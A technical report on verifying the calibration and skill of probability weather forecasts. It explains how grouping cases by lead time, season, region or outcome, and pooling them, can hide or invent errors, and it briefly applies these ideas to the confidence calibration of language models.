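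Splitting events by direction can reveal another error. In the guide's four-day temperature forecasts, a 90% chance of a day more than 4°C warmer than normal came true 85% of the time. The same stated chance of a day more than 4°C colder than normal came true only 70% of the time. Both cases had a reasonable spread of forecasts, so the gap is less likely to be noise, although the results cover only three months. A diagram that combined warm and cold events would have shown an error somewhere in between, without showing that it came mainly from the cold forecasts.

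Pooling the cool, near-normal and warm categories hides any average bias in the forecasts for each one. The three probabilities add up to 100% and exactly one category occurs, so the average stated probability and the average observed frequency are both always one third, however biased the forecasts are. In Wilks's half-month outlooks, the stated chance of a warm season was 14 points too low on average and the chance of a cool one 7.5 points too high, but these errors cancel exactly when the near-normal category is included. JMA's *Verification of Probabilistic Forecasts (Diagrams)* has an option that combines all three categories and one for each category alone.

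Another choice is between a fixed threshold and a local one. Rainfall of 20 mm in a day is common in some places and rare in others, so the base rate for a fixed threshold varies from place to place. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) instead defines extreme rain as a daily amount above the 95th percentile of the local climate for that time of year. This makes the event about equally rare everywhere, so differences between places are less likely to come from the climate alone. But someone designing a drain needs the chance of 20 mm, and good calibration for locally unusual rain doesn't show that forecasts of that chance are well calibrated.

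### Period

Most of the error in Wilks's table comes from the choice of years. The average forecast in every group was close to one third, which would have been right if 1995–98 had resembled 1961–90. But 1995–98 was warmer and wetter, and Wilks found that the forecasters had evidently not recognized this in advance. He compares them to a gambler who doesn't know that one of his two dice has two sixes and no three. The average throw is then 7.5 instead of 7, so calculations that assume fair dice are slightly wrong.

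Checking by period can expose this kind of drift. The forecasters knew more about the coming seasons than their very low overall skill scores might suggest. Their temperature forecasts had good resolution at all leads. Warm seasons were more common when the stated chance was higher, but their frequencies did not match the stated chances because the base rate had moved. Adding the missing points to every forecast would have corrected the average error in 1995–98. Wilks warns that such a correction helps future forecasts only if they have the same properties as the past ones.

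The forecasting system also changes over time. *Forecast verification* points out that models are revised and observations change in accuracy, so a result over many years describes average performance in those years and may not describe later forecasts. WMO's standard nevertheless combines all the years because there are so few long-range forecasts. JMA's season-by-season diagrams keep the years separate, but each diagram has far fewer cases.

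### Captions

Readers can tell which of these divisions a diagram uses only if the caption lists them. The rainfall caption in *Seasonal Climate Hindcast Verifications*, from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University, is a good example. It gives the years (1991–2020), the lead (lead 1), the area (land within 30 degrees of the equator, or land further away), the five models behind the forecasts, the years that define "normal" (also 1991–2020) and the date of the calculation (May 2023). It also specifies that the diagram combines all starting months and all grid points within each area.

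The diagram pools the starting months, so it gives no separate result for winter, for example. That may matter, because *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) found that the skill of the forecasts IRI had issued depended markedly on season and location. Skill is not calibration, but a large difference in skill is a good reason to check calibration separately. The diagram also could not reveal the main problem in Wilks's data, because its categories are defined from the same years that it checks, so each one occurs about a third of the time by construction.

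IRI's diagrams use hindcasts, which are forecasts that a current model makes for past dates. Hindcasts supply many more cases than a new model's real forecasts could, but nobody issued them at the time. JMA, by contrast, labels its diagrams for each season by individual year and has a separate set for hindcasts, grouped by 24 starting dates through the year.

Defining groups by degrees and days is safer than relying on names, because short labels can mislead. IRI's tropics extend to 30 degrees from the equator, while those of WMO, JMA and ECMWF's *Verification methodology* stop at 20, so a city at 25 degrees is tropical in IRI's diagram but not in the others. JMA's first week is days 3 to 9 of the forecast, and ECMWF's week 1 is days 5 to 11. In ECMWF's guide, the longer-range example is labelled "week5" but covers days 19 to 32, a two-week period that begins in the third week.

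### Weather situation

One winter day can be much harder to forecast than another, even at the same place and lead time. Modern forecasts come from ensembles, sets of simulations started from slightly different conditions. If an ensemble is reliable, its spread (how far its members diverge) should match the typical error of its average.

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Flow-Dependent Reliability*, averaged over all weather situations throughout the year and found that ECMWF's ensemble largely met this condition for the large-scale flow in the middle latitudes, out to at least ten days ahead. They then looked separately at cases with a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains and warm, moist air ahead of it. This pattern can set off clusters of thunderstorms that disturb the jet stream, and meteorologists have linked it to unusually bad forecasts for Europe several days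 later. The ensemble's spread in the jet stream was too small in these cases. The forecasts for Europe may therefore be overconfident just when they are most uncertain, even though the year-round average looks fine.

Forecasters can also group cases by spread, which is known as soon as the ensemble has run. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026) did this in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, using ECMWF's winter forecasts of pressure patterns 14 to 46 days ahead. At each location, they sorted the cases into ten equal groups by variance (the square of the usual measure of spread) and plotted each group's average squared error against its variance. If the spread is reliable, the points lie on a line with slope 1. At a point in northern Europe, the slope was 0.62, so narrower ensembles did have smaller errors, but the difference was less than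 their spread implied. In parts of eastern Canada, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a narrow ensemble gave no reason for extra confidence.

Some of the shortfall from 1 comes from the limited size of the ensemble rather than from flaws in the model. Rupp and colleagues simulated a perfect forecasting system and got a slope of 0.99 with 100 ensemble members, but a lower slope with ten. A small ensemble gives a poor estimate of spread, so some ordinary cases end up in the high-spread and low-spread groups by chance and make the groups look more alike than they are. The northern European figure came from ensembles of 50. The check concerns the size of errors, so a good slope would not prove that a stated 30% chance of rain is right.

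### Country, income and land cover

The groups so far are based on the weather or the calendar. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) instead groups forecasts by the people they serve. Its software labels each point on the globe by country or territory (231 in total), subregion (23), World Bank income class (four), and whether it is land or water. Masi and Balestriero applied it to six AI weather models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, using forecasts for 2020 up to ten days ahead. Earlier regional checks had mostly used large rectangles, some of which left out populated areas such as parts of Brazil and eastern Africa.

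All six models had unequal errors across all of these divisions. At 12 hours ahead, four of the six did worst, or nearly worst, in low-income countries. By 48 hours the order had reversed, and every model's errors grew with national income. Checking only the 12-hour forecasts would have led to the wrong conclusion about the 48-hour ones, which is a good reason to divide by lead time and place together when there are enough cases.

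SAFE measures the size of errors, not calibration. The six models each give a single value for temperature or pressure-level height, with no probability to compare with an observed frequency. Larger errors in a group don't imply poor calibration either. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where the weather varies more from day to day than in the tropics. A forecaster who stated wider uncertainty there could make larger errors and still be perfectly calibrated. Masi and Balestriero leave the causes of the differences between groups to future work. Their groups would also suit a calibration check of probability forecasts, because a place's country and income class are known before any forecast is made.

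### Groups that are known in advance

Any group used to check calibration must meet that last condition, that forecasters can tell whether a case belongs to the group when they issue the forecast. One reason is that they can then correct later forecasts. Someone who learns that 30% forecasts are too low in winter can adjust the next one issued in winter, but can't make such a correction for a group whose members won't be known until next month.

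The other reason is that the check would be unfair. Suppose a forecaster uses all the available information perfectly, so the stated probability f is the true probability given that information. If the group z is part of that information, the true probability is f for every case in group z with forecast f. The observed frequency in those cases will then be f, apart from random variation, and the forecaster passes. If z becomes known only later, the same forecaster may fail, because z may contain information about the outcome that the forecaster didn't have.

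Suppose that in some region 60% of winters are wet when El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, is active, and 20% are wet when it is not. If there is an even chance of El Niño in the preceding spring, the right forecast is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. Over many such years, 40% of winters are wet, so the forecasts are calibrated. But if someone later divides the winters by whether El Niño developed, the same forecasts look 20 points too low for El Niño winters and 20 points too high for the others. The forecaster made no mistake, because in spring it was not yet known whether El Niño would develop. It would be fair to divide the winters by the temperature of the Pacific on the day the forecast was issued, which the forecaster could have known.

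WMO's standard calls for separate results for seasons with El Niño and seasons with its cool counterpart, La Niña, if there are enough of them. Wilks also grouped his cases by Pacific temperatures during the season being forecast. For forecasts issued half a month ahead, the average probability given to a warm season was 34% when the Pacific was cool, but warm seasons occurred about 62% of the time. When the Pacific was near normal, the average forecast was 35% and warm seasons occurred about 39% of the time. Grouping by Pacific temperature is close to fair at that short lead, because the Pacific changes slowly and forecasters had a good idea of its state. At leads of up to a year they did not, so a gap between the groups could appear even with perfectly calibrated forecasts. The results can still show where skill comes from. Wilks found, for example, that much of the overall ability to forecast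 rainfall came from the warm-Pacific cases.

The same distinction applies to language models. The subject of a question is known before the model answers, so it can define a group. Hard questions can also form a group if a panel of people rated their difficulty beforehand. But if "hard" means that the model being tested got the question wrong, the outcome defines the group, and the model will look overconfident on that group however well calibrated it is.

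### Selecting cases by outcome

The clearest violation of the rule is to choose cases by what happened. Take the calibrated forecaster from the first table in this report, whose forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80% came true 10%, 30% and 80% of the time. On the 30 wet days, the average forecast was

(5 × 10% + 9 × 30% + 16 × 80%) ÷ 30 = 53%

and it rained on all of them. On the 70 dry days, the average forecast was 20% and it never rained. The forecaster seems to have badly underestimated rain on the wet days and overestimated it on the dry ones. Only a forecaster who always said 0% or 100%, and was always right, could pass this test.

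Even partial selection can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose it rained on 9 of the 30 days with a 30% forecast, and a critic remembers every wet day but only one dry day in three. The critic remembers 9 wet days and 7 dry ones, so it seems to have rained 56% of the time. Likewise, it seems to have rained on 25% of the days with a 10% forecast and 92% of the days with an 80% forecast. All three points lie above the diagonal, the usual sign of under-forecasting.

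Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this kind of selection can even make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster would know in advance and a part that nobody could. The unknowable part accounts for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster predicts the known part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those predictions. (The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so this is a huge exaggeration.) These are the average errors:

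| Cases | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| Highest 5% of outcomes | 1.35 | 1.16 |

The perfect forecaster wins easily over all cases but loses on the extreme ones, because an extremely high outcome is usually due in large part to something nobody could foresee. On average, the perfect forecast is only a third of the eventual outcome, so when the outcome is 2.1, the forecast averages 0.7. On these cases, the perfect forecaster therefore seems to underestimate extremes, and a forecaster can win by always predicting disaster.

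After real disasters, people judge forecasts by looking only at the occasions when disaster struck. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Whatever the merits of the case, those occasions alone can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated.

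The simulation above uses single-value forecasts, but the same problem arises with probability forecasts. In *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017) distinguish between grouping by the forecast, by the observation and by an external factor. They tested these approaches with the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls below all the ensemble members, between the lowest two, and so on. The histogram should be flat for a calibrated ensemble, since the observation is equally likely to take any rank. Grouping by observation made the histogram significantly uneven even for calibrated forecasts, so they recommend grouping by forecast instead.

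Grouping by forecast also has a problem, though a milder one. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* warns that dividing the cases this way can itself make an ensemble look inconsistent with the observations. The reason is similar to the one in Rupp's simulations: the cases with the highest ensemble averages include some in which the members came out high by chance, which does not make the observation any higher. Bellier and colleagues propose a graphical test to detect such artifacts.

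The simplest way to check forecasts of extreme weather is to define the extreme event first and then keep every forecast of its probability, including those after which it didn't happen. If the event is a day above 35°C, the 20% forecasts should be followed by such a day 20% of the time. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that also check forecasts of how severe the event will be. One method keeps only the days above the threshold and the part of each forecast above it. It then compares how hot the day became with how hot the forecaster expected it to become if it passed the threshold. This is fair to the forecaster, but it doesn't test the stated chance of passing the threshold. It therefore can't test forecasts of a plain yes-or-no event, which give only that chance.

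### When grouping by outcome is the right method

Discrimination, by contrast, compares the forecasts before wet days with those before dry days, so measuring it requires separating the two. WMO's standard includes a measure of discrimination, the relative operating characteristic (ROC), and states that its hit rate uses grouping by observation.

Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the calibrated forecaster says at least 80%. The hit rate is the share of wet days on which they take it, 53%, and the false alarm rate is the share of dry days on which they take it, 6%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raises the hit rate to 83% and the false alarm rate to 36%. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold, and the area under it summarizes discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The area for this forecaster is 0.81,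 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no separation.

Always predicting rain doesn't score well because the measure uses both wet and dry days. That strategy has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so its area is 0.5.

The over-forecaster from the second table, who said 20%, 50% and 90% for the same three piles of days, also has an area of 0.81. The area depends only on the order of the piles, and these percentages leave that order unchanged. For the same reason, discrimination can be measured for forecasts that aren't probabilities. Ben Bouallègue compared several warning indices for extreme rain, including one that runs from −1 to 1 and whose individual values have no statistical meaning. An ROC curve can show whether high values of that index tend to come before extreme rain, even though a value of 0.4 can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

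An ROC area should therefore never be used as evidence of calibration. In ECMWF's example for cold weather in Europe, the area fell from 0.859 for days 5 to 11 to 0.593 for days 19 to 32, even though the later forecasts were fairly well calibrated in the probability range where most of them fell. In its standard, WMO treats the ROC's inability to measure reliability as a deficiency and asks centers to publish reliability diagrams alongside it.

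## Why a pooled result can mislead

Analysts who sort forecasts into groups often still want a single pooled result. But calibration errors in different groups can cancel when pooled, and a pooled skill score can be well above zero even if the forecasts have no skill in any group.

### The pooled frequency is a weighted average

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on N₁ days in group A and N₂ days in group B, and it rains on r₁ and r₂ of those days. The pooled observed frequency is total wet days over total days, which can be rearranged:

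(r₁ + r₂)/(N₁ + N₂) = [N₁/(N₁ + N₂)] × (r₁/N₁) + [N₂/(N₁ + N₂)] × (r₂/N₂)

So the pooled frequency is an average of the two groups' frequencies, each weighted by that group's share of the 70% forecasts. For any number of groups z and any stated probability f, the same relation is

p(x=1|f) = Σ p(z|f) × p(x=1|f, z)

where p(z|f) is the share of the forecasts of f that come from group z.

Suppose that it rains after 90% of the 70% forecasts in group A and after 50% of those in group B. If each group supplies half of these forecasts, the pooled frequency is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which looks like perfect calibration. If A supplies 20% and B supplies 80%, the pooled frequency is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the forecaster appears to over-forecast rain by 12 percentage points. Only the groups' shares differ between the two cases; the forecaster and each group's frequency of rain after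 a 70% forecast are the same. With other shares, the pooled frequency could be anything from 50% to 90%.

The shares often reflect how the data happened to be collected. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling can bias results towards the conditions sampled most often, such as regions with many weather stations or days without severe weather. If group B is a region and the weather service installs more gauges there, the pooled calibration result will change even if the forecasts don't.

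### Calibration in every group is the stronger condition

The formula shows that if forecasts are calibrated within each group, they are also calibrated when pooled, whatever the mix of groups. But pooled forecasts can be calibrated even when the groups are not, as with the 90% and 50% groups.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a language model. The model attaches 80% confidence to its answers to four questions, and those answers have a 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% chance of being correct. If users are equally likely to ask each question, the model is right 80% of the time and is perfectly calibrated. But the first two questions form one group, with an accuracy of 65%, and the last two form another, with an accuracy of 95%. The model is therefore overconfident for someone who asks only questions from the first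 group and underconfident for someone who asks only questions from the second.

The guarantee covers only the groups the analyst checked. If the model lowered its confidence to 65% for both questions in the first group, it would be calibrated there, but one answer would still have a 60% chance of being correct and the other a 70% chance. If users asked the harder question more often, the group's accuracy would fall below 65%. The guarantee also does not cover a group that was not in the original data.

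A pooled result can look good even when the forecasts for a small group are badly wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70% forecasts come from one group, and the event never happens after any of them. The pooled frequency can still be 70% if the event follows about 74% of the other forecasts. The forecasts for the large group would then be only 4 points too low, which is easy to overlook, while those for the small group would be 70 points too high.

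Rodwell and colleagues found this problem in real forecasts from the European ensemble during one weather pattern. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers were not available to it.

### How the mix changes the curve

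Each group's weight in the pooled result can differ from one stated probability to the next, because a forecaster may use high probabilities mostly for one group and low ones mostly for another. Pooling can then change the shape of the curve in a reliability diagram as well as its height.

Suppose groups A and B have 100 cases each, and the forecaster uses only three probabilities, 30%, 50% and 70%. The event happens 20 percentage points more often than stated in group A and 20 points less often in group B. In the first version, group A gets 10 forecasts of 30%, 30 of 50% and 60 of 70%, while group B gets 60, 30 and 10. In the second version, the groups swap these counts.

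| Stated probability | Observed in A | Observed in B | Pooled, A gets mostly high forecasts | Pooled, A gets mostly low forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 16% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 84% | 56% |

In the first version, the pooled points are below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, the usual sign of underconfidence. In the second, they form a line flatter than the diagonal, the usual sign of overconfidence. Neither diagnosis is right for either group, because the forecaster needs to raise every probability in A by 20 points and lower every probability in B by 20 points. The pooled curves differ even though the groups are the same size in both versions, so predicting a pooled curve requires knowing both the group sizes and how often the forecaster used each probability in each group.

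### Correcting forecasts with a pooled curve

A pooled curve is also a poor guide to fixing the forecasts. With the 20/80 split, an analyst who saw only the pooled result would relabel the 70% forecasts as 58%. This would reduce the error in group B from 20 points to 8, but increase it in group A from 20 points to 32. The average squared error would still fall, from 0.04 to about 0.026, because B has most of the cases. If the two groups had equal shares, the analyst would see no pooled error and would leave the 20-point error in each group uncorrected.

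Manggala and colleagues tested both kinds of correction on language models. They grouped questions and answers by the similarity of their text, then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups. For the model Mistral on the MMLU test, with one way of asking for confidence, the gap was 0.53 before correction. Three standard corrections that ignored the groups reduced it to between 0.25 and 0.39, and three that used the groups reduced it to 0.16 or 0.17. They acknowledge that their methods' advantage may not be surprising, since they designed the methods to minimize this gap. But the result shows that a correction fitted to all the cases together can leave large errors within groups.

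Pooling can also lower expected calibration error (ECE). The pooled gap at a stated probability is the average of the groups' signed gaps, so positive and negative gaps offset each other. With the same bins and weights, the pooled ECE is therefore at most the average error within groups, and it can be zero even when the groups' errors are large.

### Skill on two islands

Skill scores have a separate problem that can occur even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in every group. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated it with an imaginary planet with two small islands, where there is no way to predict the weather beyond stating each island's base rate.

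On each island, the day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is α on the first island and −α on the second, and the event being forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island for each value of α. Each day's forecast was an ensemble of 100 random draws from that island's bell curve, independent of that day's temperature. The stated probability was the share of draws above zero.

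These forecasts contain nothing beyond the base rate, so their skill should be zero. But Hamill and Juras pooled the islands and found that the skill score rose steadily as α increased. The result for α = 1 follows from the setup. The event happens on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. Someone who states those percentages has a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.133, on each island. The pooled base rate is 50%, and a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The pooled skill score is therefore

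1 − 0.133/0.25 = 0.47

Estimating the percentages from an ensemble of 100 draws adds a little random error, which lowers the score to about 0.46. That is higher than the 0.33 for the calibrated forecaster in this report's first table, who really could tell wet days from dry ones.

The high score comes from the choice of reference forecast. Using the pooled base rate amounts to comparing the forecasts with those of someone who does not know which island they are on. The size of the effect follows from splitting the pooled uncertainty into two parts, with b_z for the base rate in group z and b for the pooled base rate:

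b(1 − b) = average of b_z(1 − b_z) + average of (b_z − b)²

The first term on the right is the Brier score of someone who always states the group's base rate. The second is the variance of the base rates between groups, which the pooled calculation counts as skill. On the islands, this variance is 0.34², or about 0.117, which is 47% of 0.25. If both islands had the same base rate, the variance and the skill score would both be zero.

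The ROC area, which measures discrimination, has the same problem. With the two islands pooled, a threshold between 16% and 84% gives a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, so the area is 0.84. On either island alone, the area is 0.5 because the forecasts are the same before warm and cool days.

Inflated scores also make it harder to compare forecasting systems. With α = 2, the base rates are about 98% and 2%, and a forecaster who only states these rates gets a pooled skill score of 0.91. A perfect forecaster gets 1, so all forecasters who improve on the base rates score between 0.91 and 1.

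A pooled reliability diagram doesn't reveal any of this, since the island forecasts are calibrated on each island and overall. In slides about their paper, Hamill and Juras describe an extreme case in which every 0% forecast comes from a place where the event never happens and every 100% forecast from a place where it always does. Both points are on the diagonal, at opposite corners, and the forecasts look perfectly sharp, even though anyone with a table of local base rates could have issued them.

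### Is the pooled score wrong?

Hamill and Juras respond in their slides to the objection that pooling only redefines the base rate and that the score is correct relative to the new one. They say people can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because the varying base rate is a lurking variable that leads them to the wrong conclusions.

The pooled score correctly measures how much better the forecasts are than a constant forecast for both islands. That comparison could matter to someone with no information about location. But the islanders know where they live, and they want the forecaster to tell them about tomorrow. Most readers of a weather skill score also know the location, so a pooled reference gives the forecaster credit for information those readers already have.

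### Groups that count for more than their size

The pooled Brier score is the average of the groups' Brier scores, weighted by their numbers of cases. The pooled skill score generally isn't the weighted average of the groups' skill scores, because each skill score divides by the reference forecast's Brier score. In their slides, Hamill and Juras give an example with two places, one forecast for each and no rain at either. The forecast is 5% at both places, but the base rate, which serves as the reference forecast, is 5% at the first and 25% at the second. The skill score is 0 at the first place and 1 − 0.05²/0.25² = 0.96 at the second. The average is 0.48, but pooling the squared errors before calculating the skill score gives 0.923.

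Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, provide a formula that explains the difference. For a score such as the Brier score, where zero is perfect, the pooled skill score is the sum over groups of

(group's share of cases) × (group's skill score) × (reference's score in the group ÷ reference's overall score)

The last factor gives extra weight to groups where the reference forecast does badly. In the example, the reference has a squared error of 0.0025 at the first place and 0.0625 at the second, so the second place gets 96% of the weight with only half the cases. Baldwin, in *Application of Multi-Dimensional Stratification in Forecast Verification*, uses the same formula for forecasts of freezing road surfaces and describes the last factor as a measure of how challenging the group is.

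When the reference forecast is each group's own base rate, b_z, its Brier score is b_z(1 − b_z), which is 0.25 for a base rate of 50% and 0.0196 for a base rate of 2%. If two towns with these base rates have equally many forecasts, the town with the 50% base rate gets about 93% of the weight in the pooled skill score. A forecaster could therefore be useless in the drier town without lowering the pooled score by much.

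The weights can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. In an invented example from Richling and colleagues, two groups of equal size have skill scores of 0.15 and 0.08, and the pooled score is 0.09. Halving the forecast errors in the first group raises its skill to 0.58 but the pooled score only to 0.13. A similar improvement in the second group raises the pooled score to 0.51. Developers who wanted a higher pooled score would focus on the second group, even if the first mattered just as much to users.

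### Rain over the United States

Hamill and Juras also measured the effect in real forecasts, using a score for forecasts that say only "yes" or "no". The equitable threat score starts from three counts: hits (the event was forecast and happened), misses (it happened without a forecast) and false alarms (it was forecast and did not happen). It then subtracts the number of hits expected by chance:

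equitable threat score = (hits − chance hits) ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

chance hits = (hits + misses) × (hits + false alarms) ÷ all cases

A perfect forecaster scores 1, random forecasts should score about 0, and the lowest possible score is −1/3. The guide *Forecast verification* gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct forecasts of no rain. It rained on 105 days and the forecaster predicted rain on 120, so we would expect about 34.5 hits by chance (105 × 120/365). The forecaster's score is 47.5/108.5, or 0.44.

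The formula for chance hits assumes that all cases have the same base rate, so pooling can mislead here too. In a second island experiment, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts for one island useless and gave those for the other a correlation of 0.9 with the observed temperature. The event was a temperature above 2. When both islands had the same variability, the event was rare on both, and their scores of about 0 and 0.42 pooled to 0.19, close to the average. The researchers then tripled the standard deviation on the second island, which raised the event's frequency there from 3% to 26% of days. That island's score rose to 0.53, but the pooled score rose much more, from 0.19 to 0.50. More than 98% of the hits now came from the second island, so the useless forecasts for the first had little effect on the pooled score.

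The test on real forecasts covered January and February from 1979 to 2003, with all forecasts made using the same model and method. The event being forecast was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours, one to two days ahead, at points about 32 km apart across the contiguous United States. Scores were much higher in the Southeast and along the west coast, where this much rain is fairly common, than in the northwestern Great Plains, where it is rare.

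Hamill and Juras got an equitable threat score of about 0.415 when they put every point in one table. They then sorted the points into six groups by base rate, scored each group separately and averaged the scores, weighted by the number of points in each group. This average was about 0.28, so the pooled score was almost 50% higher for the same forecasts. Using more than six groups made little further difference, and most individual points had scores well below 0.415.

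The pooled figure is higher partly because the pooled calculation rewards the forecasts for reflecting that the Southeast is wetter than the Plains, and partly because it gives more weight to places with frequent heavy rain, where the forecasts scored better. The gap between the two figures therefore can't be divided neatly into real and false skill. For measuring how well the forecasts do at a typical point, 0.28 is the appropriate figure.

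Pooling could also make skill look too low, for instance if the better forecasts came from places where the event was rare. In Hamill and Juras's experience, overestimates are more common.

### Simpson's paradox

A relationship in pooled data can differ from the one inside each group. This is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, whose numbers appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox*. In his example, 20 of 40 treated patients recover, as do 6 of 12 untreated ones. Both rates are 50%, so the treatment seems useless. But among men, 61% of the treated recover and 57% of the untreated. Among women, the figures are 44% and 40%. Treated patients do better in both groups, but the pooled rates don't show it because 27 of the 40 treated patients are women, who recover less often, compared with only 5 of the 12 untreated patients.

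Like the calibration frequencies at the start of this section, the pooled recovery rates are averages weighted by group shares. On the islands, the forecast is unrelated to the weather within each group but strongly related to it when the groups are pooled. Hamill and Juras (2006) called this an example of Simpson's paradox in a conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*.

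*Spurious skill?*, by Harbord (2015) of the Met Office, uses "Simpson's paradox" more strictly, only for cases where pooling changes the sign of a measure. Harbord calls a change in size "non-collapsibility", which statisticians have recognized since at least 1903. By these definitions, the islands and the US rain scores show non-collapsibility, since pooling makes skill look larger without turning negative skill into positive. Harbord wrote that forecast verifiers did not yet seem to have recognized that the sign could change, and presented an example in which it did.

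Pooling can also reverse a comparison of two forecasters' calibration. Suppose a second forecaster also says 70% in groups A and B, and the event follows 65% of the time in each. This forecaster is 5 points out in both groups, while the first is 20 points out in both. If each group supplies half the forecasts, the first forecaster's pooled error is zero and the second's is 5 points, so a pooled check ranks the worse-calibrated forecaster first.

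Brier scores can reverse like this only if the two forecasters cover different cases. If they cover the same cases, each group has the same weight in both overall scores. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.018 in a desert town and 0.18 in a rainy one, and a rival has 0.02 and 0.20. If the first makes 90% of their forecasts for the rainy town and the rival makes 90% of theirs for the desert town, their overall scores are about 0.16 and 0.04, so the first looks four times worse despite being better in both towns.

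### Remedies and their costs

Hamill and Juras recommend calculating scores separately for groups with similar base rates whenever there are enough cases. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran similarly warned against combining tables whose underlying event rates differ or might differ. He also proposed a test of whether tables can be combined, but it assumes independent cases, so it may be hard to use in meteorology.

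For readers who need a single number, Hamill and Juras suggest averaging the groups' skill scores, weighted by the number of cases in each group. A simpler method keeps the forecasts' pooled Brier score but compares it with a reference that uses each group's own base rate. On the first pair of islands, either method gives a skill of zero, apart from sampling error. But the simpler method doesn't fix the unequal weighting in the second island experiment, because groups with uncertain outcomes still dominate the reference's score.

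Averaging can also mislead, because one extreme group can distort the result. Suppose nine towns have skill scores of 0.3, and in a tenth it rains on one day in a thousand but the forecaster always says 5%. The tenth town's skill score is about −2.4, which brings the average for all ten down to 0.03. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that outliers may distort their weighted average, and that skill scores for small groups can vary a lot by chance. Small samples are one of the main reasons forecasters pool their data.

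Each group also needs its own base rate, preferably from a long and independent record. Without such a record, the analyst has to estimate the base rate from the cases being checked, and a short period may give a poor estimate. Using those cases also gives the reference forecast an unfair advantage, because it is based on the outcomes it is supposed to predict, so the forecaster's skill looks too low. Cross-validation reduces this problem by leaving out the cases being scored when estimating the base rate. Hamill and Juras used the sample's own frequencies for the US rain forecasts, which they considered reasonable with 25 winters of data.

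Another remedy is to change the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere. On the islands, replacing "above zero" with "above the island's own median" removes the false skill, because the new event happens on half of all days on each island. For rain, the event could be an amount above a local percentile, as in the definition of extreme rain given earlier. Hamill and Juras concede that changing the event may mean the analysis no longer answers the researcher's original question.

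They also ask researchers to describe exactly how they calculated a score, because small changes in method can change the result greatly. They advise testing the calculation on base-rate forecasts before trusting any score, to check that those forecasts score zero for skill. On the islands with α = 1, they would have scored 0.46.

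## A worked check: US rain forecasts by lead time, season and region

Two studies checked US rain forecasts group by group. Bickel and Kim first checked 169,163 rain probabilities that The Weather Channel published for 42 locations between November 2004 and January 2006, from the same day to nine days ahead. They and Eric Floehr, of the company Intellovations, later checked almost 13 million rain probabilities from three providers.

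### Collecting the forecasts

The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim recorded them every day. A spreadsheet macro read the web pages at 11:30 am Central time, late enough for the Hawaii and Alaska forecasts to be online. The two missed fewer than 5% of days because of outages and other problems.

They picked one major city in each state and used its lowest zip code. They later found that they needed data from separate weather stations, so they had to drop the eight cities without one nearby. The worst match was Valdez, Alaska, whose nearest station was 72 km away and differed in altitude by almost 1,600 m. A forecast of rain in Valdez could have been right even if the station stayed dry. They admit they should have started from the stations and then looked up the forecasts.

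Dropping the eight cities improved the matching but changed the regional mix. Five were in western states (Alaska, California, Colorado, Idaho and New Mexico), and the others were in Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Vermont. With one city per state, California would have had the same weight as Delaware, but dropping Stanford removed it entirely. The reference population is therefore 42 cities with a convenient station nearby, rather than the United States as a whole.

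### The same-day 20%

The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained only 18.0% of the time, so they were 5.2 percentage points too high on average. About four fifths of this error came from the 20% forecasts. It rained after only 5.5% of them, an error of 14.5 points, and they made up 28% of same-day forecasts, so they contributed about 4.1 points (14.5 × 0.28) to the total. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were accurate enough to use as stated.

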